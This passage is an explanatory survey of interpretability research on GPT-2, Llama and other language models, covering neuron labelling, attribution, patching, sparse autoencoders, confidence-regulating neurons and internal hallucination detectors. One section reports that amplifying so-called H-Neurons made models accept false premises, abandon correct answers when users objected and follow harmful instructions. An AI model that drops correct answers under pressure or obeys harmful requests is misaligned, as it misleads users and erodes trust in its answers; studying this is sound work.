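Later labelling systems improved both the sampling and the scoring. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compared labels written from the top passages with labels written from passages across the whole range of activations. Labels from the top passages were more specific but missed many weaker activations, while labels from the whole range covered more but were sometimes too vague. The team scored labels with two tests that take less compute than the older method of predicting activations. In detection,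 a language model reads the label and picks out the passages that activate the unit. In fuzzing, it judges whether the right words in a passage are highlighted. Fuzzing scores correlated at 0.69 with human ratings of 81 labels, compared with 0.60 for the older method.

A good score still doesn't show that a label describes something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used the same logic as the weight-randomising test for saliency maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, then labelled the resulting features. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the labels scored about as well as those from the trained version, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. The random models' features mostly responded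 to one or a few particular tokens. An untrained network still passes along information about which token it received, and a label that names the token can easily score well. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the label scores did not reflect this difference.

### A feature labelled "words related to confusion"

One way to look for confusion in GPT-2 is to search for the word in the feature labels on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues the internal units of language models. It lists a sparse autoencoder feature in GPT-2 small that GPT-3.5 labelled "words related to confusion". The feature comes from the hidden state after two of the model's twelve layers and is active on about one token in 6,000. Multiplying its direction by GPT-2's output table shows which tokens it would promote if the later layers did not change it. The top token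 is " confusion", with " confuse" and " misunderstanding" also near the top.

If the label is right, this feature tracks confusion as a topic. It should be active on the coherent sentence "The new road signs caused confusion" and inactive when GPT-2 contradicts itself about the height of a mountain. To find a feature that tracks muddled writing, an investigator would need coherent and muddled passages, both with and without words about confusion, and would look for a feature that is more active on the muddled passages whether or not they contain those words. That feature might still respond only to a user's bad writing. To show that it relates to the model's own failures, the investigator would need labelled outputs, such as contradictory answers sampled from the same prompt.

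### Scoring a neuron's effect

The simplest score for a neuron's effect on the output is its activation multiplied by the gradient:

score = n × (slope of the explained score with respect to n)

Here n is the neuron's activation at one token, and the score being explained can be a logit or, for a contrastive question, the difference between two logits. This is gradient times input, applied to a neuron's activation instead of an embedding. Because an activation is a single number, the result is one signed product rather than a list of products to combine. One backward pass through the model scores every neuron at every position.

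Part of a neuron's effect is visible in the weights. Apart from the final rescaling, the neuron's direct contribution to a token's logit is n × (w · u), where n is the neuron's activation, w is its output weight vector, and u is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. This contribution is nearly the whole effect for a neuron in the last layer. Neurons in earlier layers also affect the logit indirectly through later layers, and the gradient includes these indirect effects.

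Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3.0 at the end of "The nurse said", and the gap between the model's scores for "she" and "he" has a slope of 0.4 with respect to that activation. Based on this slope, setting the activation to zero should lower the gap by about 1.2. To check this estimate, the investigator changes the activation and runs the model again. The investigator can also try replacement values other than zero.

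| Replacement | New activation | Estimated change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −1.2 |
| The neuron's average over many texts | 2.5 | −0.2 |
| Its value at the end of "The mechanic said" | 0.5 | −1.0 |

Each replacement measures a different effect. Setting the activation to zero measures the neuron's entire contribution, including what it adds to almost any text. Since this neuron is rarely near zero, zeroing it may also put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. Replacing the activation with its average measures the effect of its being unusual on this prompt, and here it was barely unusual. Swapping in the value from another prompt, called activation patching, measures how much of the difference between "nurse" and "mechanic" passes through the neuron. Patching is usually the most relevant of the three for a suspected bias, where the investigator already has paired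 prompts. The prompts have to line up token by token so that the swapped value comes from the matching position.

The measured change can be much smaller than the estimate, for instance because the output stops responding once the activation passes some level. It can also be zero even though the neuron matters. If two neurons promote "she" and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, and their effect appears only when both are changed together.

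Huang and colleagues used patching for the second half of their audit. In one example, they gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but set a group of neurons to the values they had for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. Other tasks included converting units, changing the tense of verbs and naming capitals. On most tasks, neurons that the team chose by their GPT-4 labels had no more effect than neurons chosen at random, though those chosen by labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons whose activations closely followed the relevant words had far more effect than both the label-chosen and random neurons, but it still took hundreds of them to change an answer. An investigator should therefore choose neurons by their measured effect and label them afterwards.

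### The neuron that promotes "an"

Huang and colleagues found no task in which one neuron was enough to change GPT-2 XL's answer, but in GPT-2 Large one neuron is almost enough. When a text about climbing an apple tree stops after "picked", GPT-2 Large's top prediction is " an", with a probability of 64 per cent. When "lemon" replaces "apple", the top prediction becomes " a".

Applying the output table to the hidden state after each layer gives a first clue to where the choice happens. In the apple sentence, " a" stays ahead of " an" until layer 31, counting from zero, where the feed-forward network sharply favours " an". Alammar built a similar view into Ecco. After "The keys to the cabinet", it shows that DistilGPT-2 ranks "is" above "are" in the first five layers and "are" above "is" only in the last.

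The next step is to run the lemon sentence with activations from the apple sentence patched in, and to measure how much of the difference comes back:

recovery = (patched gap − lemon gap) / (apple gap − lemon gap)

where each gap is the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a". If the gap were 1 for apple and −1 for lemon, a patched gap of 0 would be a recovery of 50 per cent. Patching the whole feed-forward network of layer 31 recovers 49 per cent. Patching only neuron 892 in that layer recovers 50 per cent, so the layer's other 5,119 neurons contribute nothing useful between them.

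The result from one pair of sentences could be a fluke, but two other kinds of evidence support it. The neuron's fixed list w matches the output row for " an" far better than the rows for most other tokens, so its direct effect is to raise the logit for " an". Across about 10 million tokens of varied text, " an" is also more often the model's top prediction when the neuron is more active, and it is always the top prediction at the highest activations. It is rare for a neuron's label, weights and intervention results to all agree.

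The same search also finds neuron 1921 in layer 28, which looks like a "though" neuron if one checks only that token but also promotes "however". The "an" neuron acts late in the model, so it doesn't explain how the model determines from "apple" that a vowel is coming, which must happen in attention and earlier layers. It also doesn't account for every use of the word, since other neurons promote " an" as well. GPT-2 Large is generally poor at this choice, with " an" as its top prediction only about 1,500 times in text that contained the word about 12,000 times.

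### Neurons or sparse autoencoder features

Because so many neurons are polysemantic, researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to find better units. The first half of an autoencoder converts a hidden state h into a long list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and the second half rebuilds the hidden state from them:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and b is a constant. The autoencoder that contains the "confusion" feature turns GPT-2 small's 768 numbers into 24,576 features. With so many, each can be more specific than a neuron. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for such features scored well above labels for neurons, even when the comparison included only the most active neurons at each token.

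The features also have drawbacks. Each layer of interest needs its own trained autoencoder. The autoencoder never reconstructs the hidden state perfectly, and the part it misses has no label but can still affect the output. It is also a separate model, so an explanation in terms of its features describes an approximation of the language model.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, questioned whether the switch was necessary. They looked for circuits, meaning small sets of units that are enough to produce a behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose the right verb after openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", where "have" is correct and "has" is not. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to score every unit, kept the highest-scoring ones, set all the others to their average activations, and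 tested the result on 40 new pairs. Attention kept running as normal. They measured faithfulness as

(gap with the circuit − gap with nothing) / (gap with the full model − gap with nothing)

where the gap is the correct verb's logit minus the wrong verb's, and "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. If the full model had a gap of 5, the circuit 4.8 and nothing 1, the faithfulness would be 3.8 / 4, or 0.95. A second test averages only the circuit's units and leaves the rest alone, to check that the circuit hasn't left out other units that do the same job. The result should then be close to 0.

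About 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests, matching circuits of the same size built from autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured the features, which Arora and colleagues trace to two choices. The first was to treat the feed-forward network's outputs as neurons, although the network has mixed its neurons together by that point. Using the activations before that mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was to use Integrated Gradients, which is noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which treats the attention weights, the rescaling and the curves as constants for a given input, then multiplies activation by gradient. RelP needs one backward pass, whereas their version of Integrated Gradients needed ten.

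They also traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method returned 257 neurons. The team picked 23 with informative labels and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, strengthening or weakening the group changed the model's top answer as expected. When the team suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of the capital.

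These results are compatible with the finding that neurons are harder to label, because a neuron can be essential to an answer and still be active in many unrelated situations. Paulo and colleagues measured how well a short description predicts when a unit is active, while Arora and colleagues measured how few units it takes to control an answer. The second measure matters more to an investigator who wants to know what caused one bad word, and using neurons requires no extra training. But the evidence comes mostly from short, regular sentences with a clear right answer, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

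It is also uncertain whether the result holds for GPT-2. Llama's neurons are gated: two weighted sums of the hidden state, g and i, determine each activation,

activation = Swish(g) × i, with Swish(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

and Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may have made small circuits possible. Gating also complicates labelling. In GPT-2, a neuron that is strongly active has a large positive activation. A gated neuron can have a large negative one, and a positive one can arise in two ways. If g and i are both 2, the activation is 3.5, and if they are −1 and −2, it is 0.54. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, describe a neuron in the model OLMo-7B whose output direction matches the word "again". Its highest positive activations follow no clear pattern. Only when g and i are both negative, about 17 per cent of the time, do the top passages make sense, with the neuron active on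 words such as "once" just before "again". A tool that listed only the largest activations would have missed this.

### Does attribution over features predict their effects?

Arora and colleagues' attribution scores held up when they intervened on the model, but scores for internal units don't always. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested attribution on sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small. They trained a probe on layer 7 features to tell positive from negative film reviews, then scored each feature's contribution to the probe's output with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. They then increased 116 features one at a time and measured how far each increase shifted GPT-2's next-word prediction toward "wonderful" or "awful".

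The scores predicted the size of a feature's effect moderately well, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.28 for SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They hardly predicted the effect's direction, meaning whether the feature favoured "wonderful" or "awful". Those correlations ran from −0.16 to −0.03, and none was distinguishable from zero. When the probe was a small neural network, the three methods agreed with each other much more closely (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right.

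In a further test, the team added a positive or negative clause to neutral sentences, or deleted a sentence's only emotional word. They then used the scores to identify which features' activations had changed. The AUROC was 0.79 after an addition but only 0.52, close to guessing, after a deletion. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each too slightly to detect.

Part of the mismatch may arise because the attributions explain the probe, while the interventions measure GPT-2. A probe can rely on a feature that the model doesn't use when choosing its next word, so an attribution could describe the probe accurately and still fail the test. Arora and colleagues avoided this by taking the gradient of the same logit gap that they later measured. The GPT-2 study also covers only one layer of one model, and its correlations weakened when the team repeated the analysis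 with smaller random selections of features. The result is a good reason for investigators to compute attributions from the model's own output, and to change a feature and check the sign of its effect before reporting that it pushed the model towards a biased or mistaken word.

### Putting activations into words

Someone still has to interpret a list of neurons or features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained language models to write the interpretation directly. They used two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a hidden state and writes a few paragraphs about it. The other tries to rebuild the hidden state from those paragraphs alone, and training rewards both copies for an accurate result. The rebuilt states captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation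 in the originals.

Such descriptions can suggest causes that nobody had considered. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where it switched to Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the team to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Researchers can also edit the descriptions to try to change the model's output. When the model was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they edited the description to mention a mouse, rebuilt a hidden state from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own state. The rhyme changed about half the time.

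The descriptions also contain false statements. One might name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that details are more reliable if they recur at several neighbouring tokens. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object more fundamentally that rebuilding a hidden state accurately from a description shows only that the description identifies that state. A library's shelf mark likewise identifies a book without describing its plot. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) accordingly judges each claim in a description separately.

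More training doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether the descriptions reveal that a hint misled a model or that the model silently made something up. Results on every test improved early in training, but further training made some worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changed the training goal so that the second model predicts the whole range of hidden states that would fit a description instead of a single one. This slowed the growth of unsupported claims in three model families.

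*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) takes a more limited approach, ranking candidate phrases by how well each matches a hidden state. In a patching test, the researchers keep the same candidates, swap in a different hidden state, and check that the ranking changes with it.

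## Looking for confusion inside the model

To help detect confusion, an internal measurement has to differ between good and bad outputs. It also has to be worth the extra effort, because an investigator can learn a good deal by resampling the answer or reading its token probabilities.

### Rankings across layers

The simplest internal measurement is the logit lens, which applies the output table to a hidden state before later layers update it. Using the lens at each layer produces the ranking that gave the first clue to GPT-2 Large's "an" neuron.

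Alammar's *Finding the Words to Say* (2021) shows such rankings in Ecco. When DistilGPT-2 continues a row of 1s, the top ten tokens after the first of its six layers include no digits. The next layer gives "1" a probability of 0.03 per cent, later layers raise it to nearly 100 per cent, and the last layer lowers it to about 60 per cent. The final drop makes sense because a "2" could reasonably come next.

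Rankings can also help distinguish a bad prediction from an unlucky draw. Alammar gave GPT-2 Large a list of European Union countries that began with Austria, Belgium and Bulgaria, and the model added Chile, among others. "Chile" was only 43rd in the final ranking, while every other country the model added was in the top three. Alammar therefore blames the sampling method rather than the model, and a draw limited to the 40 most probable tokens would have ruled Chile out. But the final ranking is part of the model's ordinary output, so this diagnosis didn't require looking at the earlier layers.

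Those layers are harder to interpret. After "The keys to the cabinet", DistilGPT-2 ranks "is" above "are" in its first five layers and switches to "are" only in the sixth. The early preference for "is" may reflect only that it is the more common word, rather than confusion about the subject, since every layer also ranks "is" above "are" after "The key to the cabinets", where "is" is correct.

The information about the subject may also be present earlier, in a form that can't be decoded with the output table. *Layer by Layer* tested a model's hidden states as summaries of texts on 32 tasks and found that states from the middle layers often work better than those from the last. Anthropic designed a newer method, J-Lens, to correct for how differently early layers encode information. But according to *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers compared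 in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

A late change of ranking is weak evidence of confusion, since GPT-2 Large settled on the correct names in the list of countries only in its last five layers. Wrong answers also build up over the layers. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) plots OLMo 2's confidence layer by layer as it processes a prompt about seeing a bass at a concert and wrongly identifies the bass as a fish. Such a plot can suggest which layers to patch. To use its shape as a warning sign, an investigator would need to compare it with plots for similar questions that the model answers correctly.

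### Neurons that regulate confidence

Before GPT-2 multiplies the final hidden state by the output table, it rescales it. The step is called layer normalisation, and apart from some learned adjustments it computes

normalised state = (h − mean of h) / (standard deviation of h)

where h is the hidden state. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons in GPT-2 small's last layer that use this step to change how confident the prediction is. These "entropy neurons" have unusually large output weights, yet they hardly favour any token over another.

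The output table turns the hidden state's 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. About a dozen directions in the hidden state have almost no direct effect on any logit, and the output of entropy neurons lies almost entirely in those directions. This output increases the hidden state's norm, so the normalisation step divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

Suppose the rest of the hidden state has a length of 10 (with its mean already subtracted) and an entropy neuron adds a component of length 17.3 at a right angle to it. The new length is √(10² + 17.3²), or about 20, so normalisation makes the part of the state that affects the logits half as large as it would be without the neuron. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The entropy rises from 1.20 to 1.47 bits, but the order of the tokens stays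 the same. Doubling the sampling temperature would have the same effect.

Direct logit attribution, the n × (w · u) calculation from the previous section, misses this because it assumes that the rescaling is fixed. An entropy neuron's weights also match no row of the output table well. For most neurons in the last layer, the assumption introduces little error. Stolfo and colleagues tested this by setting neurons to their average activations over 25,600 tokens of web text and measuring the change in the model's prediction error. They ran the test once with the normalisation responding as usual and once with its divisor held constant. For 100 random neurons, the two results hardly differed. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor constant removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

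Other methods that treat the rescaling as constant probably miss entropy neurons too, including RelP, which Arora and colleagues used to find circuits in Llama. An ablation test that only records whether the top token changed would also miss them. Stolfo and colleagues found these neurons in GPT-2 and also in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

One of the strongest such neurons in GPT-2 small is neuron 2378 of the last layer. To see what it does in ordinary text, the researchers capped its activation at its average. The results suggest that the neuron acts as a hedge, making correct predictions slightly worse but reducing the error when GPT-2 is confidently wrong. In one passage, GPT-2 incorrectly predicted "otherapy" after the token "Mes" with high confidence. The neuron was active at that point and reduced the error.

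The neuron also responds to repetition. Stolfo and colleagues took 100 passages of 100 tokens each and repeated each one. GPT-2's entropy dropped sharply in the second copy, much as it does when the model gets stuck in a loop. When they capped neuron 2378 at its average from the first copy, entropy fell by up to a further 70 per cent, so the neuron had been limiting the drop. Part of its activation came from induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. Forcing one such head in layer 5 to attend only to the first token made the neuron much less active. These experiments used copied web text, so they don't establish whether a weak response from the neuron contributes to the loops GPT-2 generates itself.

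The team found a second type of neuron that adjusts confidence by moving the prediction towards or away from the general frequency of each token. They studied it mainly in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, whose training text is public. When that model is uncertain, its predictions come closer to the token frequencies. Neuron 417 in layer 23 unexpectedly increases uncertainty by suppressing common words in favour of rare ones, apparently because the model already overpredicts common words.

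Neither type detects confusion on its own. Neuron 2378 is active when GPT-2 correctly continues a repeated name, and its effect on entropy already shows in the output probabilities. Such neurons are more useful for explaining why GPT-2 ranks the same token first after two prompts but gives it a much higher probability after one of them. A map of what favoured that token over other tokens would leave out part of the cause of this difference.

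### Attribution maps as a detector

An attribution map might be expected to highlight a few relevant words when a model answers a factual question correctly, and to spread across many words when it invents an answer. *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar, 2023) gives two examples that fit this idea. When Falcon-40B was asked which Mediterranean island the resort town of Sliema is on, it correctly answered Malta, and the map concentrated on "town" and "island". When it was asked which Scottish hero became guardian of Scotland in 1297, it answered Robert the Bruce instead of William Wallace, and the map was spread over the whole question.

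Entropy can measure this spread. If a map gives one of four words 70 per cent of the credit and the others 10 per cent each, its entropy is 1.36 bits, compared with 2 bits for an even split. Over thousands of questions, entropy did not differ consistently between right and wrong answers. Maps for wrong answers had slightly higher entropy on average on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but lower entropy on questions about capitals, company founders and birthplaces.

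Snyder and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on the complete maps, and on three other signals, to see which best predicted a wrong answer. They used six models from the OpenLLaMA, OPT and Falcon families, and measured every signal at the first token of the answer. For comparison, they ran SelfCheckGPT, which samples several answers and checks how far they agree. The table gives the range of AUROCs across all models and question sets, and the average over the six models on TriviaQA.

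| Signal | Lowest to highest AUROC | Average on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients map | 0.34–0.68 | 0.56 |
| Output probabilities | 0.59–0.72 | 0.65 |
| Attention scores | 0.61–0.81 | 0.68 |
| Feed-forward activations | 0.64–0.82 | 0.70 |
| SelfCheckGPT (two versions) | 0.43–0.58 | 0.54 |

The maps did little better than guessing on TriviaQA and no better on the other questions. Attention scores and activations did best, though on TriviaQA the activations scored only 0.05 higher than the output probabilities. Training one classifier on all four signals did not improve the results.

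The test put attribution at a disadvantage because the first token was a line break in 96 per cent of answers. Most of the maps therefore showed why the model started a new line, rather than why it named Robert the Bruce. Snyder and colleagues report that using other tokens made no meaningful difference in early trials. Their maps also used vector lengths, which discard the direction of each word's influence. The hidden state at a line break is more informative than the map because the model has processed the whole question by then, so it could be used to predict a wrong answer before the model started writing it.

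The comparison also put SelfCheckGPT at a disadvantage because its 20 samples were generated at a temperature of 0.1, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time. SelfCheckGPT did no better in a trial at a temperature of 1, but that trial used only one of the models and is limited evidence against resampling.

### Neurons that predict invented answers

If activations can predict errors, perhaps a few neurons carry most of the signal. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for them by asking six models TriviaQA questions ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that a model answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without ever admitting ignorance. This selection includes steady errors, the kind that resampling tends to miss. GPT-4o marked the words that contained the actual answer, and the team measured every feed-forward neuron's contribution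 at those words:

contribution = (|n| × length of w) / (length of the feed-forward output)

Here n is the neuron's activation and w is its vector of output weights. A neuron with activation 2 and a weight vector of length 3, in a layer whose output vector has length 60, contributes 0.1.

They then trained a classifier that gives each neuron a weight θ, with a penalty on the total size of the weights:

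quantity to minimise = classification error + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …)

The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons left with positive weights H-Neurons. They make up fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons, and about ten of the 458,752 in Llama 3.1 8B. The next table compares how accurately H-Neurons and the same number of random neurons detect false answers. The test sets were balanced, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

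| Model | Neurons | General knowledge | Biomedicine | Things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 56.1% | 52.9% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | H-Neurons | 70.1% | 66.0% | 43.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Random | 61.7% | 59.4% | 80.9% |
| Mistral 7B | H-Neurons | 78.4% | 75.5% | 91.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Random | 65.2% | 61.8% | 58.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | H-Neurons | 83.6% | 72.0% | 95.9% |

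H-Neurons carry some information about errors, and a classifier trained only on general knowledge also worked on biomedical questions. For made-up things, the neurons detected nearly all the fabrications in Gemma 3 27B but did worse than guessing in Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison is only with random neurons, so it doesn't show whether H-Neurons do better than the output probabilities.

Gao and colleagues next multiplied these neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), adopt misleading claims from the prompt, abandon a correct answer when the user objected, and follow harmful instructions. The team concludes that the neurons promote a general tendency to comply with the user. However, none of these four tests measured how often the models answer ordinary factual questions incorrectly,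 and two later studies that measured this found little evidence that H-Neurons cause such errors.

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) zeroed hallucination neurons (H-Neurons) in three models. The share of wrong answers changed by 0.19 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) found a measurable effect in Gemma 3 4B. Zeroing nine H-Neurons lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, while zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 per cent. They count this as evidence of a causal role, but if the neurons were producing false answers, removing them should have raised accuracy. They also acknowledge that they didn't check whether zeroing the neurons damaged the model's abilities more generally.

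It also isn't clear that these particular neurons are special. When several neurons rise and fall together, the penalty tends to keep one somewhat arbitrarily and drop the rest. In Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. Repeating the selection on resampled training data produced lists that shared roughly 60 to 80% of their neurons. An investigator can use such a list to detect errors, but it doesn't establish that those neurons cause them.

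### Familiar names and missing facts

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) proposes a more specific mechanism for one kind of confusion, missing knowledge. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one group of features is active by default and leads the model to say it can't answer. Features that respond to familiar people and things suppress this group, which allows the model to answer. If a name is familiar enough to activate these features but the model hasn't learned the fact in question, it may make up an answer.

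*Do I Know This Entity?* found comparable features with sparse autoencoders. Some were active for entities the model could recall facts about, and others for entities it couldn't, such as unknown athletes or films. Changing these features could make a model refuse questions about known entities or invent details about unknown ones, so the features affect the model's behavior as well as predicting it.

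*Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B* illustrates this with the fictional Michael Batkin. Boosting the features that respond to the name Michael Jordan raised the model's probability that Batkin plays basketball from 3.4 to 12.5 per cent. The same work suggests that recognition is an imperfect test of knowledge. In Arabic, the model recognised the Eiffel Tower but confidently placed it in Dubai, so a detector that looked only for unfamiliar names would have missed the error.

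The autoencoders in *Do I Know This Entity?* were trained on a model without chat training, yet their features affected refusals in the chat version. This suggests that models learn to recognize entities before they learn to refuse. GPT-2 may therefore have similar features, but it was never trained to say "I don't know", so the features would have no learned refusal to suppress. An investigator could look for these features by comparing activations on real and invented names of similar length and form.

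### How good the best detectors are

A probe can also use the whole hidden state instead of selected neurons. In the comparison by Farquhar and colleagues, such a probe did clearly worse than semantic entropy. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions and found the opposite. Some of their AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B are below. SAPLMA is a probe trained on the hidden states of labelled answers, perplexity uses only the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and the other two methods compare resampled answers.

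| Task | SAPLMA | Perplexity | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Summarising | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Writing code | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Using software tools | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

SAPLMA did best on all five tasks, but in question answering, summarising and mathematics its lead over the best method requiring fewer resources was 0.05 or less. Access to the hidden states does not by itself make a detector better. On question answering, detectors that use internal states scored 0.700 on average, and those that use only the text scored 0.702.

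The probe also had an advantage over the other methods because it was trained on similar questions with labelled answers. Li and colleagues used 60 per cent of each dataset for training and part of the rest for testing. Semantic entropy needs no labels, and here it used only five samples per question, half as many as in the study by Farquhar and colleagues. A trained probe takes much less computation to run, though, because it uses activations from a single answer instead of requiring several.

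Other comparisons from 2026 disagree widely. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 for probes on one question set, HaluEval-QA, while no sampling method exceeded 0.55 on any of the paper's four sets. Scores this close to perfect may mean the probes found an easier difference between the two groups of answers, such as length or style. On TruthfulQA, the hardest of the four sets, the probes scored between 0.904 and 0.925. The paper reports each probe's score at its best layer, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

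*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports contrary results. With Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.884, while two types of probe scored 0.723 and 0.813. The ranking of the methods evidently depends on the model, the questions and the amount of sampling, so an investigator should run at least one output-only method on the same answers before claiming that a probe works better.

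### Transfer to new topics

A probe trained on one set of questions may have learned something specific to that set. Vaddi and Vaddi tested this by selecting neurons separately for six kinds of task in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, then trying every classifier on every task. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the tasks they were trained on, but only 0.563 on the other tasks, which is close to guessing.

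The classifiers trained on general knowledge scored 0.861 on that subject, but 0.604 on school science, 0.582 on legal questions and 0.510 on finding security flaws in code. Transfer worked best between law and science, with scores of around 0.7 in each direction. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements, so it usually gave correct answers higher risk scores than incorrect ones. Using a detector like this on an unfamiliar topic could therefore be worse than using no detector.

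Some of the drop may come from the change of task rather than the change of topic. Vaddi and Vaddi counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, including misjudged moral questions and financial news assigned the wrong sentiment, which are different failures from inventing a fact. Cavus and colleagues used only factual questions and found better transfer in Gemma 3 4B. A probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on questions from web searches. A probe trained on the biomedical questions transferred less well, scoring 0.969 on its own subject but only 0.626 on TriviaQA.

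A probe that works well may still reveal little about the model that wrote the text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detects hallucinations by feeding finished answers to a second model and training a probe on that model's hidden states. This is useful in practice because it works on answers from models whose weights are private. But the second model didn't write the answers, so its hidden states can only reflect the text and its own knowledge. If a probe on GPT-2's activations flags a passage that GPT-2 wrote, the probe may likewise be responding to how the passage reads rather than to the process that produced it. Running the probe on the same passage in a different model would help distinguish these two explanations. The paper covers only English and includes no claims about medicine, law or finance, where a missed error can do serious harm.

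### Is 9.11 bigger than 9.8?

All these detectors start from many labelled answers, but an investigator more often starts from a single strange answer. In 2024 Transluce, a research organisation, used such a case to demonstrate Monitor, a tool that groups a model's active neurons by label. Choi, Huang and colleagues trained the model that wrote these labels, one for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, 2024).

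Llama 3.1 8B generated the false claim that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Among the neurons active during the exchange, Monitor displayed groups labeled as relating to Bible verses and the September 11 attacks. These groups suggest that the model associated the numbers with verses or dates. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and September 11 comes after September 8, so either association might have led the model to rank 9.11 as bigger.

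Transluce tested the idea on 1,280 comparisons of numbers. The model was right 55 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. When the team zeroed 500 neurons with labels about Bible verses, accuracy rose to 76 per cent. Zeroing random neurons left it between 54 and 57 per cent. With so many comparisons, a gain of 21 points can't be sampling luck, and the results for random neurons rule out the possibility that any disturbance of this size would help. Huang and colleagues had found that neurons chosen by their labels usually had no more effect than random ones, so this result is better than their work would suggest.

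This result still doesn't prove that Llama was reading the numbers as verses. The neurons may be polysemantic and respond to any pair of numbers joined by a punctuation mark, even if Bible verses are the clearest examples among their top passages. Zeroing them might also weaken some simpler tendency, such as favouring the number with more digits. Transluce itself warns of overfitting. A team that tries several labels and group sizes can find a combination that works well on its own test questions but less well on others.

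New comparisons could distinguish between some of these explanations. If the model gets 9.8 and 9.11 wrong because it reads them as Bible verses, zeroing the neurons should correct those answers. It should make little difference for 9.2 and 9.5, where verse order and numerical order agree, and it should make the model worse at saying which of two Bible verses comes later. If zeroing the neurons improved every kind of comparison equally, their label would probably be wrong.

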